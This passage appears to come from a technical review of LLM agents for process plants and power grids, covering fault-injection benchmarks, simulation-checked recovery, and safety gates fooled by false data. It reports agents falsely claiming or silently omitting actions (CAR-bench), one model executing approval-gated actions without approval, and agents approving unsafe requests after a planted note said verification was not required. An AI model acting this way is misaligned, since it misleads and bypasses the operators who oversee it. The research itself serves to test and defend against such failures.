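After a tool fails, the agent may need a different way to reach its goal. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find one, using 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent cannot see all the tools and has to search for suitable ones, much as a plant agent searches for documents. The testers replaced some of the useful tools with ones that returned an error, returned a useless value or did something slightly different.

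GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when the testers left the useful tools alone, about 30% when only one working route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. This agrees with *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), which reviewed 27 papers and found that failures grow disproportionately with task length.

In all four models tested, tools that returned useless values, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, did more damage than tools that returned error messages. The agents passed useless values on to a later tool call in 42% of cases, but never passed on an error message. In a plant, a bad value could similarly enter a calculation, then a setpoint, and then the simulation that is supposed to check the setpoint.

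The models also failed in different ways. With faulty tools, GPT-5.4 gave up in 81% of its failures, although every task had a solution. Llama-3.3-70B stated a wrong value in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without finding an answer in 85%. The benchmark scores all of these as failures, but a control system has to handle each differently. It can switch to the fallback as soon as the model gives up, but it needs the gate to catch a wrong value and a timer to stop an endless search.

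Giving agents more attempts helped little. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, Liu, Lin and colleagues told it to continue, up to five times. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though deciding when to prompt them required knowing the correct answer, which no operator would know.

### Missing functions in a car

Sometimes an agent has no other way to fulfil a request, and it should say so. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, tested whether agents do this, using a simulated in-car assistant with 58 tools for navigation, charging, climate, lights and other functions. In 90 of the tasks, they removed a tool, one of its settings or part of its result, making the request impossible to fulfil. The agent passed if it admitted this.

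GPT-5 admitted that a function was missing at least once in three attempts on 82% of these tasks, but in all three attempts on only 60%. The corresponding figures were 71% and 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 45% and 31% for GPT-4.1. The gap matters when drivers request the same missing function every day. A language model played the driver and judged the admissions, and its mistakes alone kept GPT-5 from passing all five attempts on 8 of the 90 tasks.

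GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done something that it had no tool for. GPT-5 more often omitted something without saying so, which accounted for about 70% of its failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed in these tasks. For example, one rule requires a weather check before the assistant opens the sunroof, and GPT-5 tended not to mention when it could not carry out the check. This is a reason for a plant to have the gate confirm that each required check took place, instead of relying on the agent's report.

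CAR-bench also partly accounts for physical consequences. In tasks that the agent can complete, a wrong action counts as a failure even if the agent later reverses it, because an unexpected movement could distract the driver. But the simulated car does not drive into a new situation while the agent is thinking.

### The time that checks take

The Monitor made an average of 6.4 additional model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps. At the average response times Kirmayr and colleagues measured, 6.4 calls would take about 7 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.1 seconds per call), 34 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4 (5.3 seconds per call), and almost two and a half minutes with GPT-5 (22.7 seconds per call).

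In the steam-tank example, a first attempt and one retry take 60 of the 70 seconds before the fallback takes over. Seven seconds of supervision would still leave time for the retry, but with 34 seconds of supervision, the first attempt alone would take 69 seconds. The agent could then gain 11 percentage points in correct answers but lose its only chance to correct a rejected plan. This comparison is rough because a plan with fewer steps would need less supervision.

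Checks in ordinary code are much faster than calls to a model acting as judge. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the checks added less than 10 milliseconds per run, while each call to the judge took 1.2 seconds. The system called the judge on only 3.1% of actions, so the average delay was 0.073 seconds per run. A designer with a hard deadline still has to allow for the full 1.2 seconds or more, because doubtful actions go to the judge.

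*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that using a model to verify every plan takes 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, and much more when the verifier repeatedly sends a plan back. *Policy as Code* (2026) instead has the agent act through program code on CAR-bench. The code can make several dependent tool calls in a row, and the tools enforce the fixed rules, so the model does not have to respond after every step.

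Designers have little other data on these delays. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) compared six systems that check agents during operation and found that only one reported its delay in milliseconds. None of the studies it covered reported how much longer a whole task took.

Most fault-injection tests, like most other agent tests, have no deadline, so their success rates include recoveries that would come too late in a plant.

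Waiting for a single timeout can use up the available time. RetryRealistic allows 30 seconds for a command on the computer. If the tank's first sensor reading took that long to fail and then succeeded on the second try, the first attempt would end after 65 seconds instead of 35. With a five-second timeout, it would end after 40 seconds and leave time for a retry. Short timeouts work well for readings, which the harness can repeat without changing anything, but for commands they increase the risk that a valve moves after the harness has stopped waiting.

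## Simulated process plants: agents that plan recovery from equipment faults

Unlike most fault-injection tests, a simulated process plant calculates how tanks, pumps and reactors respond to the agent's commands. Retrieval, planning, tool calls and checks then run together, and researchers can trace a failure to the step that caused it.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues built such a system in *From Detection to Action*, extending the design from *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025). They tested it on two simulated plants. One is a mixing unit modelled on laboratory equipment at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. Liquid fills three tanks and then moves to a fourth in a fixed sequence, through a main pump or a bypass pump. The agent decides which valves and pumps to switch on at each stage. The other plant is a stirred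 reactor with a cooling jacket, where three conventional controllers regulate inflow, level and temperature, and the agent only changes setpoints.

### One fault, step by step

Suppose deposits build up on the reactor's cooling surface, a fault known as fouling. The system handles it as follows:

1. **Monitoring.** Conventional software compares the measurements with their normal ranges. The cooling valve keeps opening but the temperature still rises, so the software reports a fault and supplies its description.
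2. **Retrieval.** A prepared query fetches part of the plant's graph: the permitted operating states, the conditions for moving between them, and the limits.
3. **Planning.** A call to the language model selects a target state.
4. **Action choice.** Another query fetches the equipment involved and its permitted commands. A second model call then proposes setpoints for temperature, level and inflow.
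5. **Simulation.** The digital twin applies the proposal to a copy of the plant that has the same fault.
6. **Validation.** Ordinary code checks the predicted result against the interlocks, the operating limits and a maximum recovery time.
7. **Retry.** After a rejection, the system repeats the planning or the action choice, depending on which was at fault.
8. **Fallback.** On the reactor, a fixed control policy takes over once the agent exceeds the limit of five retries.

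In the run that Vyas, Gill and colleagues describe, the cooling valve was already near its limit, so the agent lowered the inflow. The reaction then produced less heat and the temperature came back under control, but the reactor also made less product.

### Completed runs

They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
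|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

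The published success totals for the mixing unit are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, although five faults with ten runs each make only 50. The other ten are probably the fault-free runs done beforehand with each model. Without them, the totals would be 50 of 50 and 41 of 50, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate would drop from 85% to 82%. The reactor totals, 28 of 30 and 23 of 30, include only runs with faults.

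On the reactor, a run counts as a failure if the fallback has to take over, even if the plant keeps operating. The agent solved the stuck-valve problem in 4 of 10 runs, but the other six were not necessarily accidents.

Ten runs are also too few to establish reliability. An agent that fails a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten.

### Extra pumps, detours and failed retries

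In the action step, GPT-4o-mini never left out a valve or pump that the plan required, and its only errors were switching on extra devices. When the fault was a weakened pump, the planning call correctly chose a route that avoided it, but the action call reconsidered the fault and often switched that pump on too. Of the 184 devices the action call switched on under this fault, 71 were not part of the plan.

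The faulty sensor caused errors in the planning step instead. GPT-4o-mini sent liquid through the bypass when the normal route still worked, and only 65% of its planning decisions were correct. The action call then followed these faulty plans exactly, so a check that only compared the actions with the plan would have missed the error.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues suggest restricting the action call to devices that the chosen route permits. But on the mixing unit, the graph already lists the devices for each state, so ordinary code could look them up without a second model call. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where rules already cover the problem.

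With GPT-4o-mini, retries rescued four of the nine runs that needed them under the weakened pump, two of six with the faulty sensor, and none of six with the reactor's stuck cooling valve. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the same stuck valve every time, with about two retries on average. The feedback helped GPT-4.1-mini because it could work out a different answer, while GPT-4o-mini kept proposing setpoints that did not restore the reactor.

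An earlier study, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, found a similar difference when models had to plan a path through a network of operating states. On networks of 20 to 25 states, a small Llama model found a valid path 25% of the time at first and 30% after up to five retries. GPT-4o-mini went from 85–90% to 100%. The retry instructions excluded paths that had already failed, but most retries repeated one of them.

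A fixed number of retries can therefore waste time. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend capping how often the same kind of failure may recur, and telling the model which limit the plan broke, by how much, and which device was involved. The steam tank allows time for only one retry. If the model has already failed in the same way on this fault, the harness could skip that retry and call the fallback sooner.

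### Checking a plan by simulating it

Language models are poor substitutes for a simulator. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a model predicted that a small heater's temperature would rise by 3.7 °C between the 3rd and the 30th second, but the heater's equations give a rise of about 0.5 °C. In other calculations, models ignored heat loss or gave two heaters the same power even though one was already hotter.

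*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared simulation with other checks on a larger simulated plant that produces acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight conventional controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. The agent can change setpoints and the production rate, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows how many ended in a stop with each model and check.

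| Check before a command | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by a second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Written rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The written rules helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, far more than simulation did. They require the agent to cite trusted measurements, name the hazard and follow the plant's procedures, but do not predict what the command will do. When a single pump failed, Llama took no action without the rules but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with them. Filling in the required record may have guided it to a usable command, although the setups also differed in planning and feedback.

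For the other three models, the choice of check made little difference. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

These results also leave open how much a language model adds. Starting a standby pump when the main one fails is a simple rule that conventional software could follow, and it helps in at least eight of the 18 scenarios. Vyas and Mercangöz compared their agents with having no agent, but not with such a rule. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* similarly criticizes earlier demonstrations because most used a single piece of equipment and had no full conventional control system for comparison. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* has a stronger design, comparing its agent with two kinds of conventional control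 and with the same agent without a simulation check, using ten random variations of each case.

Checks mattered more when the agent could act repeatedly. In a separate series, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault persisted. There were nine plant stops with no further check, eleven with review by a second model call, and five with either simulation or the written rules.

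In one of these scenarios, an unchecked agent made a fault worse. A drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The inner loop then drew off even more liquid, and the plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began. Without an agent, it would have kept running for 36 minutes. With the simulation check, the system reduced production and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, so less liquid left the drum and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

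Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a list of actions the agent was permitted to take in the four scenarios where the column's condenser lost cooling. No single action kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might work, but if none does, a better model would not help and a controlled shutdown would be the right decision.

### Faults that the simulator does not contain

In *From Detection to Action*, the monitoring software identifies the fault for the agents, so the success rates don't reflect mistakes in diagnosis. *OperAItor* includes diagnosis. When the software first detected a problem, its diagnostic rules ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano did so in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini did so in 18. Some faults look alike at first. For example, a blocked gas vent and a biased pressure sensor both disturb the pressure reading.

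These mistakes did not affect the simulation check in *OperAItor* because the check used an exact copy of the plant, including its actual faults. A real digital twin would need an estimate of the fault. If the agent mistook a blocked vent for a bad sensor, the twin would simulate a working vent and could approve a plan that depends on it. Handling unforeseen faults is one of the main reasons for using a language model, but Vyas, Gill and colleagues note that their twin can only test actions against faults that somebody has already modelled.

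More information about the plant did not reliably improve the agents' decisions. Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six scenarios that had gone badly, varying the background information given to GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. With the plant graph, the agents avoided a stop in zero to four of twelve runs, depending on what else the prompt included. Without the graph, they did not avoid a stop in any of eight runs. In several runs, both models proposed sending more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was draining, even though the prompt included the drum's level and how its controllers worked.

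### How long a decision takes

On the mixing unit, a planning call took 2.4 seconds with either model. An action call took 2.2 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.0 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. Whole runs averaged 33 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. Besides the model calls, this time went to graph queries, simulation, checks, logging and retries. Each run includes several decisions, because the system calls the model at every stage of the filling and emptying sequence, whereas the 35 seconds in the steam-tank example are for a single decision.

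The reactor usually needed only one intervention per run. An action call averaged 2.1 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.7 seconds with GPT-4o-mini, while whole runs took 52 and 43 seconds, respectively. The run times include the time the plant took to stabilize, so they do not show how quickly the agent decided.

*OperAItor* reports that decisions with GPT-5 nano took an average of 8 seconds when the system only checked that the command was valid, 20 with review by a second model call, 28 with the written rules and 118 with simulation. In the simulation setup, running the plant model took 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions, so a faster language model would have saved little time. Simulation took this long partly because of retries. In the series with repeated decisions, only 3% of decisions passed the simulation check on the first proposal.

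The simulation was paused during these decisions, so the results may look better than they would in real time. In one scenario, the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails, and the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm this fault. A two-minute delay would leave about 290 seconds for the agent to decide and for the standby pump to take effect. GPT-5 nano's average of 118 seconds would fit within that time. With the same simulation check, Qwen3 8B averaged 336 seconds and Mistral 7B averaged 405 on the researchers' own hardware, so the plant would stop before either model had decided.

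An agent can also take longer to decide when the plant keeps changing in the meantime. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, decisions averaged 34 seconds on two small physical heaters and 12 seconds on their digital twin, which paused for planning. The real heaters kept running on the previous command while the model retried. New readings then conflicted with the expected state, which led to more retries and gave the heaters more time to change. Tests on a paused twin could therefore underestimate decision time on the real plant.

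One solution is to choose a process that changes slowly enough. *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) describes a simulation of dairy barn ventilation in which each agent handled one control loop and made decisions every five minutes. In one version, fixed priority rules settled any conflict between agents, whatever the language model proposed. Such rules need no simulation, but engineers have to work out the priorities in advance.

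### Programs written before the plant runs

Du and Chan's offline design also avoids the delay by having the language model write the control program in advance. Factories run such programs on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, valves and other equipment, often many times a second.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such programs work. Its benchmark has 100 tasks, such as positioning a table or moving parts between machines, and 473 test cases that vary the starting state, the equipment's response times or the requests. Six models each wrote three programs per task. Every program ran with a simulated plant whose sensors responded to the program's commands.

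GPT-5.5 completed 84% of cases in both the easy and medium tasks, but only 25% in the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. Overall, it completed 63% and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 61%. GPT-4o completed 2%, mostly because its programs failed a basic check and never ran. The recovery results for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model of the same generation, may therefore be poor evidence of what current models can do.

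Many faults in the programs appeared only when the plant ran. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed the basic check of program structure and signals, 37% then failed the task, broke a safety rule, or did both. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task in 758 cases but broke a safety rule in 71 of them.

In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. Suppose the gripper takes between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds to close and the program waits 0.15 seconds. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift leaves the part behind. The commands are in the right order, so reading the program may not reveal the problem. A better program would wait until a sensor confirms that the gripper is holding the part.

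Waiting for a sensor can also cause a failure. In another task, a gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor signalled when the part arrived. The program waited for this signal before opening the gripper, so the part never moved. A language model had also written the formal requirements used to verify the program, and they contained the same mistake. The program passed verification but failed all three test cases.

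This method was one of four that Kim and colleagues tested in which GPT-5.5 was combined with extra steps such as document search, compilation or formal verification. The four methods completed between 53% and 63% of the cases, compared with 61% when GPT-5.5 wrote the program directly. Doubling the time that the finished programs had to complete their tasks changed the success rate of each of the six models by at most 1.3 percentage points. Most of the failures therefore came from the programs' logic rather than a lack of time.

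Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated equipment with measurements from real machines, so passing these tests would not show that a program is ready for a factory.

If the tank's steam valve sticks and the installed program doesn't cover that fault, someone has to intervene or write a new program. On a sample of 18 tasks, GPT-5.5 took a median of 99 seconds to write a program. The tank's interlock would trip after 90 seconds, before anyone could test the new program.

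## Power-grid experiments: the agent and its safety check share wrong data

In *OperAItor*, each plan could be checked against an exact copy of the plant, but grid operators have no such copy. Many points on a power grid have no live sensor, so software estimates conditions there from the available measurements, forecasts and equipment records. The agent plans from this estimate, and the gate usually tests the plan against the same one. An error in the estimate can lead the agent to propose a dangerous plan and the gate to approve it.

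### The agent proposes and physics decides

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a gate of this kind on a standard model of a small grid, with 14 connection points (called buses), five generators and 20 lines. The agent can propose changing a generator's output, disconnecting a line, cutting the supply to some customers, or doing nothing. The gate handles each proposal in three steps:

1. It checks that the command has the right form and that its values are in range.
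2. It calculates how power would flow through the grid after the action.
3. It checks that the grid would stay in one piece, that no line or generator would exceed its limit, and that not too many customers would lose power.

If the proposal fails, the grid stays as it is and an operator receives a list of the limits the action would have broken. In Rafy's example, someone tampers with a work order and the agent then opens a heavily loaded line to clear an error code. The first step alone would miss this.

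A random generator, rather than a language model, proposed the actions in the 1,000 trials. Half of the trials represented an attack on the agent, and in those 500 the generator chose an unsafe action 421 times. Checking only the form of the command stopped none of these actions, and a filter for suspicious wording let 210 through. The gate stopped all 421, and 95% of its decisions took less than half a millisecond.

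But Rafy used the same grid model to run the gate and to decide which actions were unsafe. The perfect score therefore shows only that the program follows its own rules. In a separate test, Rafy kept the gate's model unchanged and altered the grid that the model was supposed to describe. The table shows how many of the truly unsafe actions the gate then approved.

| Size of the error | Demand at each bus differs from the measurement by up to this much | Every line's true limit is this much lower than the gate assumes |
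|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand do less harm than errors in the line limits, because some demand errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, while the limit errors are all in the same direction. If the gate uses a limit of 100 megawatts for a line whose true limit is 80, an action that raises the flow to 90 passes the check and overloads the line by an eighth.

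Rafy assigned the line limits artificially, so a real grid would give different percentages. The error is realistic, though. According to the US energy regulator FERC, operators who use fixed or seasonal line limits may at times overestimate how much power the system can carry.

Other safeguards depend on the same condition. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for their grid gate, but it assumes that the live grid behaves exactly like the simulator. The monitor in a Simplex architecture also has to know the plant's true state.

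### Genuine numbers from the wrong source

A gate can also enforce rules that do not depend on the state of the grid. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for control-room operators on a model of the Greek transmission network. Operators ask questions in ordinary language, and the language model chooses among nine tools that look up data or run calculations. A layer of ordinary code enforces four rules:

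- Only tools on an approved list can run.
- No request can exceed a fixed number of steps.
- Tools with side effects need an operator's approval.
- Every number in the results comes from a tool or from the request itself. The model writes only a reference, and the code inserts the value with its unit and time.

All four rules held in each of 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs with deceptive instructions and corrupted data. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, one model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without waiting for approval, and the data supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took almost two seconds.

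An answer can follow all four rules and still be wrong. In 11 of 310 ordinary requests, the main model chose the wrong source, date, hour or number of records. For example, an operator asked for the next day's forecast of electricity demand, and the model retrieved the forecast of generation instead. The number was genuine, so the answer passed the check. The answer names its source, so an attentive operator could notice the mistake, but Mylonas and colleagues have not yet tested whether operators would. The stakes were also low, because the actions that needed approval only started simulations and forecasts.

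*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) checks agents' outputs against measurements and the laws of power flow. In its simulated rural grid, one trained model forecasts demand and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and a very small language model sets the batteries and limits the renewable generators every 15 minutes. When GridAnchor finds values that contradict the measurements or each other, it replaces the suspect value, queries the later agents again and, if necessary, corrects the final action.

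Bahi and Masrur introduced about 126 episodes of false output in each run of 16 simulated days. Without protection, 0.07% of the voltages were outside the permitted range. In the worst case, a mix-up of units or scale in the language model's output raised the voltage at seven buses above the limit. With GridAnchor, no voltage left the range, and the system held back only 8.9% more renewable energy than a controller that knew the true state of the grid.

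Simpler methods did almost as well as GridAnchor. A standard test for bad data and a plain power-flow simulation, each combined with GridAnchor's repair procedure, left 0.0002% of the voltages out of range, and the difference may be due to chance. The repair procedure therefore seems to matter more than the elaborate detector.

GridAnchor mostly missed outdated messages whose values were consistent with each other. If an agent repeats its whole message from an hour earlier, the old values still obey the laws of power flow, so the physics gives little sign of a problem. Bahi and Masrur falsified only the agents' output and left the measurements correct apart from ordinary noise. If the measurements are false, comparing the agents' output with them can make matters worse.

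### A backup with the same fault

People in control rooms have also relied on wrong data without knowing it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) describes how this contributed to the large August 2003 blackout. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stalled. When the main computer failed at 14:41, a backup took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later.

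The operators did not know that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was in order. At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly switched off, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it. The operators relied on their outdated information and discounted reports like this one. FirstEnergy's system was still sending correct measurements to its neighbours, so the callers had more accurate information about the grid than FirstEnergy's operators did.

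The backup failed because it had the same fault as the main computer. The phone calls were useful because they reached the operators by another route, although the operators did not act on them. An agent's safety check also needs to receive information by a separate route, and it needs the authority to overrule the estimate it shares with the agent.

### A true grid that only the scoring program can see

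Qianxue Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how gates behave when they rely on the same false data as the agent. When solar installations feed electricity into a local grid, the voltage near them rises. The grid operator caps their output to keep the voltage from exceeding its upper limit, which is 5% above the nominal value, or 252 volts on a 240-volt supply. Each test case is a request to raise some of these caps.

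Xia used two simulations of the grid. The first represented the true grid and was a standard 123-bus model with 26 solar installations added. Only the program that scored the results had access to it. The agent and the gate used the second, the operator's digital twin, which combines equipment records, readings from a few grid sensors, demand forecasts and the values that the solar installations report through their manufacturers' internet services.

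All 1,654 requests were near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They would have brought the highest voltage to between 249.6 and 255.6 volts, scaled to a 240-volt supply. The ordinary gate simulated each request on the twin and ran two standard statistical tests for bad data. When the data were correct, it approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones.

Xia then simulated an attacker who controlled everything the solar installations reported. Unlike accidentally damaged tool results, these false values were designed to agree with one another, and such data can pass the standard tests. The ordinary gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, though it would have rejected nearly all of them with correct data.

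Xia compared several ways of making the gate safer:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase record | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| With a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| With a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Recalculates from new readings by the solar installations | 82% | 29% | 18% |
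| Tests whether four independent meters agree with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Recalculates from four independent meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Recalculates from the meters and tries part of the request | 3% | 12% | 22% |

A safety margin works badly here because an attacker who knows the margin can compensate for it, and the margin also blocks many safe requests. Asking the solar installations for new readings hardly helps, since the attacker falsifies those too.

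### Measured voltage plus predicted rise

The independent readings come from customers' electricity meters, which send them over a separate channel that the attacker in this study could not alter. The gate's rule is simple:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit

Suppose false data lead the estimator to put the voltage at 247 volts when it is actually 250, and the request would raise it by 4 volts. The ordinary gate calculates 247 + 4 = 251 and approves the request. A meter at that point reads 250, so the independent gate calculates 250 + 4 = 254 and rejects it.

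The rule also limits how far an approved request can push the voltage above 252 volts at a metered point. In Xia's tests, the meters are typically off by 0.7 volts and the twin by 0.2 volts. If the meter reads too low and the twin underestimates the rise by those amounts, the voltage can reach at most 252.9 volts. False solar data do not raise this maximum unless they also distort the predicted rise.

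The gate recalculates the voltage because comparing the meters with the estimate isn't strict enough. An error of 1 or 2 volts can look like ordinary meter inaccuracy but still hide a violation, so the comparison let 58% of the unsafe requests through.

The choice of meters also matters. Xia's gate reads the meters at the four points with the largest predicted voltage rise. When it instead chose the points with the highest estimated voltage, unsafe approvals increased from 3.2% to 15%, because false data could keep it from choosing the point in danger.

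The complete gate, which also tries part of the request first, approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests and none that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, but it rejected 22% of the safe ones. Nearly all of the safe requests it rejected were close to the limit. Without the trial step, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. Better meters would help more than a looser rule. With a fixed meter error of 0.1% instead of 0.5%, false rejections fell from 36% to 9%, and the gate approved fewer unsafe requests.

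Adding meters involves a similar trade-off. Going from one reading to sixteen reduced the share of unsafe requests that the complete gate approved from 19% to 0.2%. But false rejections rose from 11% to 37%, because each additional meter is another chance for a reading to be slightly too high.

### Why the same readings helped less inside the estimate

Xia found it much less effective to add the four meter readings to the estimator, the program that calculates the state of the grid from all the available data. An engineer might prefer this approach because it would produce one improved estimate for everyone.

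An estimator computes the grid state that best fits all its inputs, so four correct readings only partly offset the false values from 26 solar installations. In Xia's tests, the added readings typically removed only 16% of the false shift in voltage at the metered points. In the example above, where the estimate is 3 volts too low, that correction would raise it from 247 to about 247.5 volts. Adding the 4-volt rise gives about 251.5 volts, and the gate still approves.

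For a fair comparison, Xia adjusted both methods to aim for the same share of rejected safe requests. The direct check then approved 8.4% of the unsafe requests, and the extended estimator approved 31.9%. Even with sixteen meters, the estimator approved 15%, about the same as the direct check with one meter.

Giving the solar data very little weight closed most of the gap and brought the estimator down to 10.4%, but this requires the designer to know in advance which source to distrust. The reweighted estimator did better than the direct check when the attacker controlled only the installations that had made the request, because the remaining solar data were still correct. The direct check is therefore safer when a whole channel may be false, though estimation can be better when only a small part of the channel is false.

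Xia next let the attacker tailor the false data to each gate. In the independent gate, only the measured voltage was independent. The twin still used solar data to predict the rise, so the attacker got 87% of the unsafe requests through. When Xia had the twin calculate the rise from the operator's own output caps instead, 20% got through, compared with 78% for the estimator with the four added readings. Of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, 1.7% passed the independent gate and 43% passed the estimator. A determined attacker can still cause violations, though rarely large ones, and Xia tested only a limited set of attacks.

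### Wrong records are harder to catch

Local grids usually have three live wires, called phases, each with its own voltage. A small solar installation often feeds into just one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire.

Suppose a solar installation is on phase B but the records put it on phase A. A neighbour's meter on phase B correctly reads 250 volts. The twin assigns most of the voltage rise to phase A and predicts a rise of only 1 volt at the neighbour's meter, so the gate calculates 251 volts and approves the action. The actual rise is 4 volts, and the neighbour's voltage reaches 254. The meter's phase also comes from the operator's records, so the gate may misinterpret even a correct reading.

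To catch such errors, the gate first carries out a half or a quarter of the request and compares the actual rise with the prediction. If the twin predicts a rise of 1 volt for the whole request, it predicts 0.25 volts for a quarter of it. The meter would show a rise of 1 volt for that quarter, a gap of 0.75 volts. But repeated readings by the same meter typically vary by about 0.24 volts, so a gap of that size between two readings could be chance. Trying half the request would double the gap to 1.5 volts and make the error much clearer. The gate uses the smaller trial when the meters show little room below the limit, so the test is weakest when a mistake is most likely to cause a violation.

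With both this trial and the meter check, the gate approved 12% of the unsafe requests when a phase record was wrong, compared with 42% for the ordinary gate. The gate with both checks also rejected 30% of the safe requests. Xia considers those rejections correct, because the model of the grid was wrong and an operator should look at it.

Other mistakes in the records did less damage. When a power line had a higher resistance than the records stated, unsafe approvals were 24% with the ordinary gate and 10% with the independent one. The standard tests did catch a record that showed the wrong switch positions. The ordinary gate then approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected all the safe ones, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the record.

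Wrong phase records are common enough to matter. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) reports that up to 10% of the phase labels in some local grids are incorrect or unknown. In *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* (2022), checks confirmed that a utility had recorded the wrong phase for 37 of 450 meters on one line and 25 of 637 on another.

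### Claude agents usually checked without being told

The results so far do not depend on who makes the request. Xia also tested three Anthropic language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5). Each agent could run the estimator and the twin, read up to 12 customer meters, and try part of the request once. It could then approve the request fully or partly, reject it, or refer it to a person.

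The agents avoided the ordinary gate's failure. Xia had expected them to repeat it because their tools returned the same false estimate. Without being instructed to, the agents read the independent meters in 89 to 100% of cases. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced, rejected or referred the request. Across two versions of the attack, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. A simple script that relied on the estimate caused one every time.

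In some cases, the data included a misleading note in which the company that manages the solar installations said verification was not required. With this note, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the solar installations rather than where the twin predicted the largest rise. The note did not affect Opus.

| Agent | Violations, false solar data | Violations, false data and the note | Violations, wrong phase record | Total left with the enforced gate |
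|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 | 4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 | 0 |

The last column shows the results if every decision had also had to pass the independent gate. The gate would have prevented seven of the eight violations across the three models. Eight violations are too few to establish which model is safest.

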